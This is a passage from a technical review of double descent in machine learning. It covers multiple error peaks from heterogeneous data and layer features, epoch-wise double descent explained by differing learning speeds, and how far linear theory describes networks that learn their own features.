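Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*, found another peak by counting all the parameters of a network instead of only those in its last layer. They studied ridge regression on the features of a linearised network, which has one feature per parameter. With $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of width $m$, the network has $p=m(d+1)$ parameters.

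The first layer supplies $md$ of these features and the second layer supplies $m$. The first-layer features can fit all $n$ examples once $md$ reaches $n$, at about $p=n$. The second-layer features can do so only once $m$ reaches $n$, which occurs at $p$ of order $n^2$ if $d$ grows in proportion to $n$. In one of their simulations, with 24,000 examples and 3,000 inputs, the two transitions are at widths of about 8 and 24,000. The wider network has some 72 million parameters. Test error had a high peak near the first transition and a small bump near the second.

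The bump is small because the first-layer block adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the kernel (the matrix of similarities between examples), exactly as a ridge penalty does. When Adlam and Pennington reduced the initial size of the second-layer weights, which weakens the first-layer block, the bump grew into a sharp spike. They therefore attribute the bump to the second-layer features. Their exact formulas for the full model cover only the region where $m$ is comparable to $n$, so the evidence that both peaks appear in one curve comes from simulation. The best width was usually infinite, but in one noisy case it lay between the two peaks.

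This all concerns a model with fixed features. Its nonlinear activation produces the features, but the peaks come from fitting linear weights to two blocks of very different size.

### Linear regression with as many peaks as one likes

A curve can have several peaks without a nonlinear activation either. Nakkiran and colleagues gave an early example with 30 Gaussian input features, 15 with variance 10 and the rest with variance 1. As the number of examples grows, the error of ordinary linear regression peaks at about 15, where there are just enough examples to match the number of high-variance features, and again at 30. With a well-tuned ridge penalty, the error falls steadily.

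*Multiple Descent* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) studies linear regression with a fixed number of examples, adding input variables one at a time. Below the interpolation threshold, adding a variable never reduces the error in this setting, because the labels depend only on variables already in the model, so a new one adds variance without supplying missing information. From eight variables past the threshold onwards, for any chosen sequence of rises and falls, there is a distribution of inputs that produces it. The proof requires the true weights to be zero, or random and small compared with the noise.

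Adding a Gaussian variable with a suitable variance reduces the error. To raise the error, Chen and colleagues add a variable whose distribution has three narrow bumps, at $-\mu$, 0 and $\mu$, each with probability one third. All $n$ training examples fall in the middle bump with probability $3^{-n}$. Training then sets the variable's weight from tiny values near zero, and a test input at $\mu$ multiplies that weight by a large number. Moving the outer bumps further out can raise the average error by any amount. With ten examples, however, only about one training set in 59,000 falls entirely in the middle bump, so an average over a few dozen runs would probably miss the very large rises. Chen and colleagues say that such complicated curves are rare outside careful constructions, and that adding the same variables in a different order can give a different curve.

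### Mixing data from sources of different scale

A more natural way to get several peaks is to pool data from different sources. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob, 2026) studies the model $f(x)=v^\top Wx$, where $W$ is a fixed random matrix with $m$ rows and training adjusts only $v$. The width $m$ is therefore the number of trained parameters, and $f$ is linear in $x$ because the activation is linear. The same true weights $w_*$ generate all the labels, without noise. The $n_1$ examples from the first source have covariance $\Sigma$. The $n_2$ examples from the second have covariance $\varepsilon\Sigma$ with $\varepsilon$ very small, so their inputs are $\sqrt\varepsilon$ times as large. The total is $n=n_1+n_2$, and there are more input variables than examples.

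The result is easiest to follow when $\Sigma$ is the identity and $w_*$ has length one. The $m$ random features span only $m$ of the $d$ input directions, so on average they miss a fraction $1-m/d$ of the squared length of $w_*$. The missing part acts like label noise, as omitted variables did in the derivation of the single peak. When $\varepsilon$ is tiny, errors on the second source add almost nothing to the training loss, so training settles the first source's examples before the second source has any influence. There are three ranges of width:

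- If $m<n_1$, the model in effect fits only the first source. The single-peak formula gives an error of $\big(1-\frac md\big)\frac{n_1}{n_1-m}$, which grows without limit as $m$ approaches $n_1$.
- If $n_1<m<n$, the model fits the first source exactly and has $m-n_1$ weights to spare for the second. The error is $\big(1-\frac md\big)\frac{m}{m-n_1}\cdot\frac{n_2}{n-m}$. The first ratio is the cost of fitting the first source exactly, which falls as $m$ moves away from $n_1$. The second is the cost of nearly fitting the second source, which grows as $m$ approaches $n$.
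- If $m>n$, the model fits everything, and the error is $\big(1-\frac nd\big)\frac{m}{m-n}$.

For a finite $\varepsilon$, the peak at $n_1$ is rounded, with a height of about $\frac12\big(1-\frac{n_1}{d}\big)\sqrt{n_1/(n_2\varepsilon)}$. The peak at $n$ remains infinite. With 500 examples from each source, 2,000 input variables and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the exact formula of Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob gives these errors on the first source:

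| Width $m$ | Error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.19 |
| 400 | 3.98 |
| 500 | 38.3 |
| 600 | 5.23 |
| 750 | 3.75 |
| 900 | 6.19 |
| 1,000 | infinite |
| 1,100 | 5.50 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 |
| no limit | 0.50 |

Setting every weight to zero would give an error of 1, and only the widest models here do better. If the two sources had the same scale ($\varepsilon=1$), the error below $m=n$ would be $\big(1-\frac md\big)\frac{n}{n-m}$, and the peak at 500 would disappear.

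The error in this example rises from the start, so the curve has two peaks but only two descents. An initial descent requires inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob prove that when the variance in the $j$th direction is proportional to $1/j$ and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the error falls three times if $n_1$ exceeds $\big(\sum_{j\le d} 1/j\big)^2/\sum_{j\le d} 1/j^2$. For $d = 2{,}000$, 41 examples from the first source are enough.

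In their theorem for $K$ sources, each additional source can add a peak. If the scales are widely separated and $d>n$, the error on the largest-scale source peaks at $K$ widths: $n_1$, $n_1+n_2$, and so on up to $n$. With fewer input variables, the theorem guarantees only the peaks at cumulative sizes below $d$. They omit the proof, calling it analogous to the two-source case, but a simulation agrees with the theorem. Four sources with 50, 100, 200 and 250 examples, and variances from 1 down to $10^{-7}$, gave peaks near widths of 50, 150, 350 and 600.

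They suggest that such differences arise when two hospitals record the same measurements in different units. That example doesn't quite fit the theorem, which assumes that both sources share the same true weights, so shrinking one source's inputs also shrinks its labels. Hospitals that predict the same outcome from different units would need different weights. The general framework allows this, but the two-peak theorem doesn't cover it.

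Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob also tried real images, from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They took 500 images and shrank the pixel values of some of them, leaving a quarter, a half or three quarters at full size. The extra peak appeared near $m=n_1$ each time, while the other stayed at 500. In a second experiment, with 300 images, they applied a nonlinear transformation to one group so that its variance was spread more evenly across directions. This also produced one peak near $n_1$ and another at 300. These experiments show that the result doesn't depend on Gaussian inputs. But the labels always came from a random linear function of the pixels, so the experiments don't test whether the result also occurs when a model learns to recognise digits or objects.

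*The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear regression with noisy labels, where each example may have its own covariance. If every example varies at least a little in every direction, and all the covariances have the same principal directions, it finds only the classical peak, however much the examples differ. This is compatible with the extra peak in the two-source model, because the paper counts only peaks where the error becomes infinite as the ridge penalty vanishes, and the extra peak is finite for every positive $\varepsilon$.

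Huang and colleagues get several infinite peaks when some examples don't vary in some directions. If 300 examples vary only in one half of the input directions and 700 only in the other half, the problem splits into two separate regressions. These peak when $d/2$ equals 300 and 700, so the combined curve peaks at $d=600$ and $d=1{,}400$. Their general theorem locates the peaks when the groups overlap. Data augmentation can have this effect. With 100 original examples and five copies of each, shuffling the variables within small blocks produced peaks that the original data didn't have. Gene-expression data pooled with less varied synthetic samples from a generative network also gave two peaks.

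### Telling the causes apart

Linear regression's generalisation curve can have any number of peaks, so the number of peaks does not show that the mechanism is nonlinear. Measuring where each peak lies, what moves it, and whether it remains without label noise is more informative.

| Cause of the peak | Position | With clean labels | A change that should affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The linear part of the features fits label noise | $n=d$ | disappears if the true relation is linear | a more nonlinear activation shrinks it |
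| Random features only just fit the data | $n=p$ | remains | averaging over random features flattens it |
| Second-layer features of a linearised network | $m\approx n$ | remains in simulations | larger initial second-layer weights shrink it |
| Sources of different scale | $m\approx n_1$ | remains | giving the sources equal scales removes it |

The position of a peak on a single curve may not identify its cause, because $n_1$, $d$ and $p$ can be close together. Varying two quantities at once works better. When the width of a random-features model changes, the linear peak stays at $n=d$ and the nonlinear one moves along $n=p$. When the total number of examples is fixed and only the mixture changes, a peak caused by differing sources moves with $n_1$. Timing also helps to distinguish the peaks. In the networks that d'Ascoli and colleagues trained, the linear peak formed early in training and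 the nonlinear one late. The test with clean labels is harder to apply to real data, where anything a linear function can't represent acts like noise.

Peak positions are also less clear with real images. When d'Ascoli and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with very noisy labels, they found a broad region of high error below $n=d$ instead of one clear linear peak. With tanh activations, this region contained two peaks, at about 3% and 1% of $d$. They attribute the two peaks to the uneven variances of image data, by analogy with the 30-input example. Rescaling the inputs so that all directions have equal variance would test this explanation.

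Every cause in the table operates in a model that is linear in its trained parameters. To test whether a peak requires feature learning, one has to train the network and its linearised version on the same data and compare the curves. Adlam and Pennington did this for a ReLU network with 750 inputs and 6,000 examples. Both versions had a peak near $p=n$ and a bump near $m=n$, so neither required the network to learn new internal representations. The two versions' errors differed noticeably, and the gap shrank as the network became wider.

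## Can a linear model explain error that falls, rises and falls again during training?

Rohin Shah accepted in 2019 that linear regression might explain double descent over model size and amount of data, but didn't see how it could explain double descent over training time. In regression, a model past the interpolation threshold fits the noise in its labels less harmfully than a model at the threshold. Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that for the same thing to happen within a single training run, a network would have to memorise the noise in one way and then, with more training, memorise it again in a way that generalises better, which he thought "rather implausible".

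According to linear theory, a network's error can fall a second time even if the network keeps the noise it has fitted, because it is still slowly learning something else.

### One direction overfits while another is still learning

Suppose the inputs vary along independent directions, so that gradient descent learns each weight separately. If weight $i$ starts at zero, then by time $t$ it has covered a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda_i t}$ of the distance to its final value, where $\lambda_i$ is its learning speed. The final value is $\beta_i+\xi_i$, the true weight plus an error that comes from fitting noise. At time $t$ the weight therefore differs from the true one by

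$$-e^{-\lambda_i t}\,\beta_i+(1-e^{-\lambda_i t})\,\xi_i$$

To get the excess test error, we square this, average over the noise and multiply by $m_i$, the mean squared size of test inputs along the direction. The cross term vanishes because $\xi_i$ averages to zero. Adding up the directions gives

$$E(t)=\sum_i\Big[a_i\,e^{-2\lambda_i t}+v_i\,(1-e^{-\lambda_i t})^2\Big]$$

where $a_i=m_i\beta_i^2$ is the signal in direction $i$ and $v_i=m_i\,\mathbb E[\xi_i^2]$ is the noise that the model will eventually fit there. The first term is squared bias, which falls during training, and the second is variance, which rises. If both $a_i$ and $v_i$ are positive, the direction has a U-shaped error curve of its own. Its lowest value is $a_iv_i/(a_i+v_i)$, at time $\ln(1+a_i/v_i)/\lambda_i$.

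With a fast direction ($a=1$, $v=0.5$, $\lambda=1$) and a slow one ($a=1$, $v=0$, $\lambda=0.01$), the total error starts at 2.00. At $t=1.1$ the fast direction's error reaches its minimum of 0.33, but the slow direction's error has hardly fallen, and the total is 1.31. By $t=4$ the fast direction has overfitted and its error has risen to 0.48, while the slow direction's error has fallen only to 0.92, so the total has risen to 1.41. After that the fast direction barely changes while the slow one keeps improving, and the total falls to 0.64 at $t=100$ and 0.50 in the limit, where all the remaining error comes from fitted noise.

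The error falls, rises and falls again only for some values. If the slow direction learned at a tenth of the fast one's speed, its progress would outweigh the overfitting and the error would never rise. Here the fast direction has to learn at least about twenty times faster than the slow one. The error also never rises if the noise $v$ in the fast direction is below about 0.2, and if $v$ is above about 1.6, the error falls a second time but ends higher than its first minimum. If the slow direction has as much noise as the fast one ($v=0.5$ in both), the error rises again after the second fall, from a minimum of 0.83 near $t=110$ to 1.00.

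### Why the slow directions have to be clean

The error falls a second time only if the directions that gradient descent learns slowly contain more signal than noise. This seems to contradict the linear explanation of the interpolation peak, in which noise most affects the directions with small singular values $s_i$, because gradient descent learns those same directions most slowly.

How much error label noise adds along a slow direction depends on why the direction is slow. Fitting noise of variance $\sigma^2$ along direction $i$ adds $v_i=m_i\sigma^2/s_i^2$ to the test error. If inputs in general vary little along the direction, test inputs do too. With many examples, $s_i^2$ is about $nm_i$, so $v_i$ is about $\sigma^2/n$, the same as in a fast direction. But near the threshold, a direction may be slow only because the training inputs happen to vary little along it. Test inputs still vary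 along it as usual, so $v_i$ is very large, and learning this direction makes the error rise late in training.

*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (Heckel and Yilmaz, 2020) therefore studies features that vary little but have large weights. One simulation used 4,200 examples and 700 features. Of these features, 600 had a standard deviation of 1 and a true weight of 1, and the other 100 had a standard deviation of 0.1 and a true weight of 10. Every feature then contributes the same amount of signal, but the model learns the low-variance features 100 times more slowly, as in the two-direction example. Averaged over 100 runs, the simulated error followed the paper's version of the formula closely but was slightly higher.

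Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, instead give all inputs equal variance and put noise only in the faster directions, because this is enough to produce the effect. Restricting the noise this way is less natural, since randomly chosen wrong labels would put noise in every direction. They say the right model of noise for deep networks remains an open problem.

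Error can fall, rise and fall again even without label noise. Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, analyse linear regression with a group of fast features and a group of slow ones, and give their main formulas for noise-free labels. Until the model learns the slow features, their contribution to the labels acts as noise for the fast ones, just as omitted variables did in the theory of model size. Suppose there are 1,000 fast features, 1,000 far slower ones with the same total signal, and 3,000 examples. The error starts at 1. Once the model has fitted the fast features, the error is 0.75, up from about 0.65 a little earlier. Of that 0.75, 0.50 comes from missing the slow half of the signal and 0.25 from the noise that half creates. Once the model has learned the slow features too, the error falls to zero.

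Linear theory thus allows epoch-wise double descent on clean labels, although Nakkiran and colleagues found none in their eight clean settings. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) reports a possible case. Its networks sorted simulated particle collisions into four classes, one a hypothetical supersymmetric process and the others ordinary background. Large networks showed epoch-wise double descent on 7 million events in which some classes were much more common than others, but not on 800,000 events with balanced classes. The paper suggests that the imbalance changes how quickly the network learns different features. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the imbalanced dataset is also almost nine times as large.

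### Changing the learning speeds

If differences in speed cause the second fall, equalising the speeds should remove it. In the formula, speed affects when a direction reaches its lowest error but not how low that error is. Heckel and Yilmaz prove that the best strategy is to give each direction its own step size so that all directions reach their lowest error at the same time. In the example, giving both directions a speed of 1 is enough to leave a single U-shaped curve. Its minimum is 0.40, at $t=1.6$, which is lower than the 0.50 that unlimited training reached with the original speeds.

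In a deep network, one can set a separate learning rate for each layer, though not for each direction. Heckel and Yilmaz first analysed this for two-layer networks. They proved an upper bound on the error that is again a sum of U-shaped curves, whose timing depends on the step sizes and initial weights of the two layers. The proof applies only to extremely wide networks in the lazy regime. In a simulation with noise-free labels from a linear rule, the error of a two-layer network showed double descent when both layers used the same step size. With a step size 80 times smaller in the second layer, the double descent disappeared and the network predicted better.

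They then tried this on the five-layer CNN from the 2019 experiments, trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. Linearising the network at the start of training showed that the fast directions belonged mostly to its last layer. Lowering the learning rate of that layer alone removed the double descent and reduced the lowest test error reached during training. For a ResNet18, lowering the learning rate in the later half of the layers had the same effect.

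This is good evidence that the relative speed of the layers matters. It is weaker evidence for linear dynamics, because slowing the last layer also forces the earlier layers to do more of the fitting. That may change the features the network learns, which could not happen in a fixed-feature model.

Adding a layer affects learning speed even without nonlinear activations. Olmin and Lindsten (2024), in *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks*, consider starting weights that let each direction evolve independently. If $z$ is the product of a direction's weights in the two layers, it follows

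$$\frac{dz}{dt}=\sqrt{\gamma^2+4\eta^2z^2}\;(c-\ell z)$$

where $\ell$ is the variance of the inputs along the direction, $c$ is their covariance with the labels, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ measures how unequal the two layers are at the start. When $\gamma$ is large, the speed depends mainly on $\ell$, as in ordinary regression. When $\gamma$ is zero, it depends on $c$ instead. Covariance with the labels is therefore an additional cause of different speeds, and one that regression with a single layer lacks.

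The extra layer can also bring the speeds closer together. If two directions carry equal signal, $c$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\ell}$, so a hundredfold difference in speed in a one-layer model becomes tenfold in a two-layer model with $\gamma=0$. A theory that uses speeds from ordinary regression may therefore get the timing wrong even for a network that can represent only linear functions.

### Testing the noise threshold

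Stephenson and Lee derived several predictions from their linear model and tested them on ResNet18s of four widths. They used CIFAR-10 with up to 10% wrong labels and repeated each combination with ten random seeds.

| Prediction of the linear model | Result for ResNet18 |
|---|---|
| With clean labels there is no need to stop early | held: test error fell steadily at every width |
| Models well below the interpolation threshold have no double descent | held: little or none at the two smaller widths |
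| Models far above the threshold have none either | not seen, even at about 1.4 times the standard width |
| Double descent needs a minimum amount of noise | held: it emerged at about 2.5% wrong labels |
| With a lot of noise, the first minimum is the lowest | held: at 10% wrong labels, stopping early was best |

The noise threshold is the linear model's most impressive success, because here the model does more than reproduce a known shape. Between the two noise levels there is also a range where the second minimum is lower than the first, so stopping training at the first would give a worse network. For the standard width, this range was roughly 2.5% to 5% wrong labels.

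The failed prediction is only weak evidence against linear theory in general. Stephenson and Lee assume inputs with equal variance in every direction, which produce very different learning speeds only near the threshold. With 0.9 features per example, a large model learns the fastest direction about 1,400 times as quickly as the slowest. With 0.1 or 10 features per example, the ratio is less than 4 among the directions it learns at all. Heckel and Yilmaz use features with different variances, so their model can have a double descent far from the threshold. Stephenson and Lee also suggest that their largest ResNet18 may still have been too small for the effect to vanish.

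Stephenson and Lee then removed the slow features. Principal components are the directions in which a set of images varies most, and the large ones mostly describe coarse patterns. When they kept only the 100 largest components of the training images, which hold 90% of the variance, the double descent disappeared. (The paper gives the share of wrong labels as 10% in one place and 20% in another.) The ResNet18 could still fit its training data, so a failure to memorise doesn't explain the disappearance. But test accuracy dropped, as one would expect if the discarded components were informative. Part of the drop may also come from a mismatch between training and test data, because the test images kept all their components.

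A less destructive intervention was to finish training the last layer early. At each stage of training, Stephenson and Lee left the rest of the network unchanged and used an approximate formula to set the last layer's weights to the values they would eventually reach. This removed the double descent at noise levels from 0% to 40%, and it gave a lower test error than ordinary training whenever there was noise.

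So when its test error peaked, the network's earlier layers already contained what was needed for good predictions. This is encouraging for a linear explanation, because the last layer is linear in its own weights. However, the replacement formula is nearly the same as least squares, whereas the network had trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The experiment therefore changed both the loss and the training time, and either change could have improved the predictions.

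### Weight decay as a limit on training time

Pezeshki and colleagues tested their model by varying weight decay. In their analysis, training for time $t$ with learning rate $\eta$ and ridge penalty $\lambda$ has roughly the same effect as training to the end with a penalty of

$$\lambda+\frac{1}{\eta t}$$

As training continues, the second term shrinks and the model can learn slower features. If $\lambda$ is large, the total never becomes small enough for the model to learn the slow features. The linear model therefore predicts a double descent with little weight decay and a U-shaped curve with moderate weight decay. With a lot of weight decay, the model should learn the fast features without overfitting.

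They found all three patterns in wide ResNet18s trained for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 15% wrong labels, averaged over 50 random seeds. The match is only qualitative. For the linear model they plotted squared error, with slow features whose scale was a hundredth of the fast ones', and for the networks they plotted the share of misclassified images. They did not measure the scales of the features in the networks. (They describe the slow features in the linear model as 100 times slower, but their formula squares the ratio of scales, which makes the gap 10,000.)

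In the linear model, a wide enough gap in learning speed between the fast and slow features turns double descent into a U-shaped curve, because the slow features would take impractically long to learn. The U-shaped curves of language models trained on repeated text might have the same explanation, but testing this would require varying both weight decay and the length of training.

### Learning speeds or effective complexity?

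Heckel and Yilmaz reject Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation that longer training raises effective model complexity past the size of the training set. In Heckel and Yilmaz's linear regression, the examples far outnumber the features, so the model never comes close to fitting its noisy labels, but its error can still fall, rise and fall again. Olmin and Lindsten add that Baldi and Chauvin had already observed the effect in 1991 in a model that didn't have more parameters than data. Both examples show that a training run can produce this curve without crossing an interpolation threshold. They don't refute Nakkiran and colleagues' 2019 hypothesis, which concerns neural networks trained on "natural" data.

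Measurements of bias and variance also suggest that the error curves over model size and over training time have different causes. As a model grows past the threshold, its variance typically rises to a peak and then falls. When Heckel and Yilmaz estimated the bias and variance of the five-layer CNN during training, the variance kept rising, while the bias fell, rose and fell again.

The formula for independent directions predicts that variance rises, but it can't produce a rise in bias, because every bias term in it falls throughout training. Wrong class labels may account for part of this mismatch. They pull the average prediction away from the true class, whereas the formula assumes noise that averages to zero. That could explain why bias rises, but not why it falls again.

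In Stephenson and Lee's experiment with the last layer, the network goes from fitting few examples to fitting all of them without a peak. They regard this as, strictly speaking, a counterexample to the complexity hypothesis, but the hypothesis is compatible with a missing peak.

Effective complexity explains the role of network size better than differences in learning speed do. Small networks that never fit their training data showed no second descent in the 2019 experiments, and hardly any in Stephenson and Lee's, but Heckel and Yilmaz's theory does not rule out double descent in such networks. However, effective complexity does not explain why the effect should begin at about 2.5% wrong labels, or why a lower learning rate in one layer should remove it. Differences in learning speed naturally account for both.

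### When the noisy labels stay fitted

Shah's objection concerned what happens to the memorised noise during the second fall. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) examined this by training three fully connected networks, with two, four and six hidden layers, on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong, and measuring the loss separately on correctly and wrongly labelled training images.

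For about 100 epochs, the largest network learned only the correctly labelled images. From then until about epoch 7,000, it memorised the wrong labels as well, and test loss rose. Test loss then fell until training stopped at epoch 100,000, even though the network continued to fit the wrong labels, slightly better than before. The two smaller networks fitted the wrong labels just as well by the end of a million epochs but had no second descent, so fitting the noise is not enough to start one.

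Kubo and colleagues also compared how the networks processed correctly and wrongly labelled images. For each class, they averaged the activity in a hidden layer over the correctly labelled images (say, frogs labelled "frog") and over the wrongly labelled ones, then measured how similar the two averages were. As the networks memorised the noise, the averages moved apart, most of all in the later layers. In the two larger networks, test images that the network classified correctly resembled the correctly labelled training images, and misclassified ones resembled the wrongly labelled images. They interpret these results to mean that part of the network learns the general patterns while the rest memorises the exceptions.

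They argue that differences in learning speed can't explain good predictions from a model that has fitted its noise perfectly. This is wrong as a general claim, because in the two-direction example the error falls from 1.41 to 0.50 while the model keeps all the noise it has fitted. Linear dynamics can also produce the order in which the largest network learned. Correctly labelled images share patterns that make up the fast directions, while random wrong labels have little in common, so a linear model needs many slow directions to fit them.

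But their data raise a difficulty for the simple formula. When examples far outnumber features, training inputs and test inputs vary in the same way, so a slow direction adds about as much to training error as to test error. In the two-direction example, the slow direction would still add about 0.92 to the training error at the peak, and the second fall would appear in both curves. The largest network, however, had already fitted both groups of training images well by the time its test loss began to fall. A linear model with more features than examples could behave more like the network, because test inputs may vary a lot in directions that the training inputs barely cover, but fitting noise in those directions also raises test error the most.

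No fixed-feature model can predict the changes in hidden activity, which *Two Speeds of Learning* also found. The paper compares a network's own last layer with a linear probe, a new regularised linear classifier trained on the same internal features. During an epoch-wise double descent, the probe predicted clean labels better than the network did, which agrees with Stephenson and Lee's result that a better last layer removes the peak. But the features also got worse while test accuracy was falling, as the classes became harder to separate robustly. During the recovery, the features of the training images lined up more closely with the wrong labels than with the correct ones. A linear last layer may explain much of the peak, but linear dynamics can't explain why the features deteriorated.

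### A rise without overfitting

*A Dynamic View of the Double Descent* (Borkar, 2025) also uses two speeds but explains the rise differently. It considers a loss $f(x,\epsilon y)$, with small $\epsilon$, that depends strongly on some parameters $x$ and only weakly on others $y$. Gradient descent first moves $x$ close to its best value for the current $y$, which is the first descent. Much later, $y$ moves slowly towards its own best value while $x$ keeps adjusting to the current $y$. This is the second descent. The function $f$ needn't be quadratic, so the argument isn't limited to linear models.

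In the middle stage, the steps in $x$ and $y are similar in size, but the loss has much higher curvature in $x$. The parameters then zigzag across a narrow valley, and Borkar argues that the accumulated jitter raises the error until the steps in $y$ dominate. Established results on processes with two time scales support this account of the first and last stages. The argument for the rise is qualitative, as Borkar acknowledges, and the paper contains no experiments.

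Borkar's account also seems to explain something else. Borkar describes a rise in training error, whereas in the experiments training error keeps falling while test error rises. Jitter should shrink with smaller steps, but in the formula at the start of this section error rises even when the steps are infinitely small. Borkar's rise doesn't depend on wrong labels either, so it doesn't explain the noise threshold. The account might apply to runs in which the learning rate is too high.

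### The missing slow features

In linear regression, one can compute from the data which directions the model learns slowly. But nobody has shown which features cause the second fall in error in a deep network, so the linear account can fit almost any curve by adding together U-shaped curves with suitably chosen speeds.

One candidate is the distinction between shape and texture in images. In *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*, Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels and estimated what share of the units in its last convolutional layer responded to shape and what share to texture. Test error fell until epoch 12, then rose until epoch 41. The correlation between test error and the share of shape units was 0.90 in the first phase and 0.77 in the second, but −0.03 during the second descent, from epoch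 41 to epoch 1,000. On CIFAR-100 the two were hardly related even in the first two phases, and with 60% wrong labels the correlation changed sign.

This measure of shape and texture didn't capture what the network learned during the second descent. Stephenson and Lee's experiment suggests the network may have learned fine detail in the images, but removing 10% of the images' variance is a crude way to isolate that detail. A sharper test would estimate the signal, noise and learning speed of each direction from the network early in training, then use them to predict when test error changes direction and how far it falls.

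## Do networks that learn their own features follow the linear account?

Linear theory assumes that a model's features are fixed and describes how well training can weight them. A neural network learns its features from the same noisy examples it is fitting. The linear results apply with little modification if those features barely change during training, but only some of them apply if the features change a lot.

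### The lazy regime

In the lazy regime, training barely moves a network's parameters from their initial values $\theta_0$, and the network is approximately

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The largest term that the linear approximation leaves out is $\frac12(\theta-\theta_0)^\top\nabla^2_\theta f(x;\theta_0)(\theta-\theta_0)$, so the approximation is good when the network can fit its data with only small changes to its parameters.

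How far the weights can move before the linear approximation fails depends on where they start. In the two-weight network $f(x)=abx$, suppose both weights start at 10 and the product $ab$ has to rise by 1. Each weight moves by only 0.05, and the first-order term accounts for 99.75% of the change. If both weights start at 0.1, each has to move by 0.90, and the first-order term accounts for only 18%. The speed at which gradient descent changes the product is proportional to $a^2+b^2$, which rises by 1% in the first case and about a hundredfold in the second.

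Width can have the same effect as large initial weights. If a two-layer network adds up the contributions of its $m$ hidden units and divides by $\sqrt m$, shifting every unit's weights by $\delta$ in a helpful direction changes the output by about $\sqrt m\,\delta$ to first order and $\sqrt m\,\delta^2$ to second order. Changing the output by 1 takes a $\delta$ of about $1/\sqrt m$, so the second-order part is also about $1/\sqrt m$ and vanishes as the network widens, which makes very wide networks lazy. If the sum is divided by $m$ instead, $\delta$ has to be about 1 and both parts are about 1 at any width, so even very wide networks are not lazy.

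Linear theory applies to a lazy network because training is then least squares with the gradients as features. Let $J$ be the matrix with one row per training example and one column per parameter, holding the gradients at $\theta_0$. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, give the end point of gradient descent on the squared error:

$$\theta=\theta_0+J^+\big(y-f(X;\theta_0)\big)$$

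This is the minimum-norm solution from before, with $J$ in place of $X$ and the distance from $\theta_0$ in place of the norm. Small singular values of $J$ amplify whatever the features can't represent. An untrained network also usually has a random non-zero output, and Ba and colleagues observe that this output acts like extra label noise.

Real training departs from these conditions. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks* that the standard theory needs the weights to stay very close to their starting values throughout training and can't handle regularisers or noisy gradients. They extend part of the theory to noisy gradient descent with weight decay.

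The argument fails when a network learns features, because $J$ changes as the parameters move. No single matrix then has singular values that determine both the learning speeds and the final error, and the end point depends on the whole path the parameters take.

### Training the first layer instead of the second

Ba and colleagues asked whether the peak over model size still appears when the first layer is trained. Their inputs are $d$ independent standard Gaussian variables, the true relation is linear with noise, and $n$, $d$ and the width $m$ all grow in fixed proportion. Training only the second layer gives a random-features model, with the usual peak at $m=n$, but when only the first layer is trained, the error doesn't depend on the width.

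Their formulas for a network with no nonlinear activation make the contrast concrete. With twice as many inputs as examples, noise of variance 1 and $\|\beta\|^2=16$, the excess errors are:

| Width $m$ | Only second layer trained | Only first layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5n$ | 25 | 9 |
| $0.9n$ | 97 | 9 |
| $n$ | infinite | 9 |
| $2n$ | 18 | 9 |
| $10n$ | 10 | 9 |

They prove that the error is also independent of width for smooth nonlinear activations when the first-layer weights start either extremely close to zero or unusually large. Their simulations with a nonlinear target had the same pattern. They conclude that the mechanism known from least squares "might not translate" to networks trained by gradient descent.

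But linear theory still describes the network in both cases. When the weights start large, the network trains in the lazy regime. When they start near zero and stay small, the activation is nearly linear over the range in use. Since the second layer is frozen, the output is then nearly linear in the trained weights, and training amounts to minimum-norm regression on the raw inputs. A fixed-feature model therefore shows the missing peak in both cases.

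The peak is missing because the theory describes widths comparable to $n$, whereas the peak that Adlam and Pennington found for first-layer features lies at a width of about $n/d$, or about eight hidden units in their simulation. Ba and colleagues say that the threshold may lie below the range they study.

The two starting points do differ in how the error changes with the number of examples. With near-zero initial weights, the error is infinite at $n=d$, as in ordinary regression. With large initial weights, this peak disappears even though the model learns no features. The error stays finite because the nonlinear activation acts as a ridge penalty, as it does in wide random-features models.

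### Learning features without a nonlinear activation

Deep linear networks, whose only nonlinearity is in training, learn features too if all their layers train together.

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, solved the first moment of this process exactly. They gave an extremely wide network one gradient step from random weights, then compared the similarities between examples in each hidden layer before and after. If $K$ is the matrix of similarities between the raw inputs, and $\eta$ is the step size, the matrix in layer $\ell$ becomes

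$$K+\frac{\eta^2}{n^2}\cdot\frac{\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)}{6}\;K\,yy^\top K$$

The added piece has rank one and points along the part of the inputs that correlates with the labels. It is 14 times as strong in the third layer as in the first, and 385 times as strong in the tenth.

They then fitted a ridge regression to the new features. Its predictions are those of the same regression on the original inputs, all multiplied by the same constant $c\ge1$. Without a ridge penalty, $c$ is exactly 1, because both models have to reproduce the training labels. So in this setting, one step of feature learning changes the representation but leaves the interpolating model unchanged, including its fit to the noise.

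With a penalty, the learned features undo some of the shrinkage but also amplify noise. Feature learning can beat a well-tuned penalty on the original features if the inputs vary strongly along a direction that also predicts the labels, but no amount of it will if the inputs vary equally in all directions.

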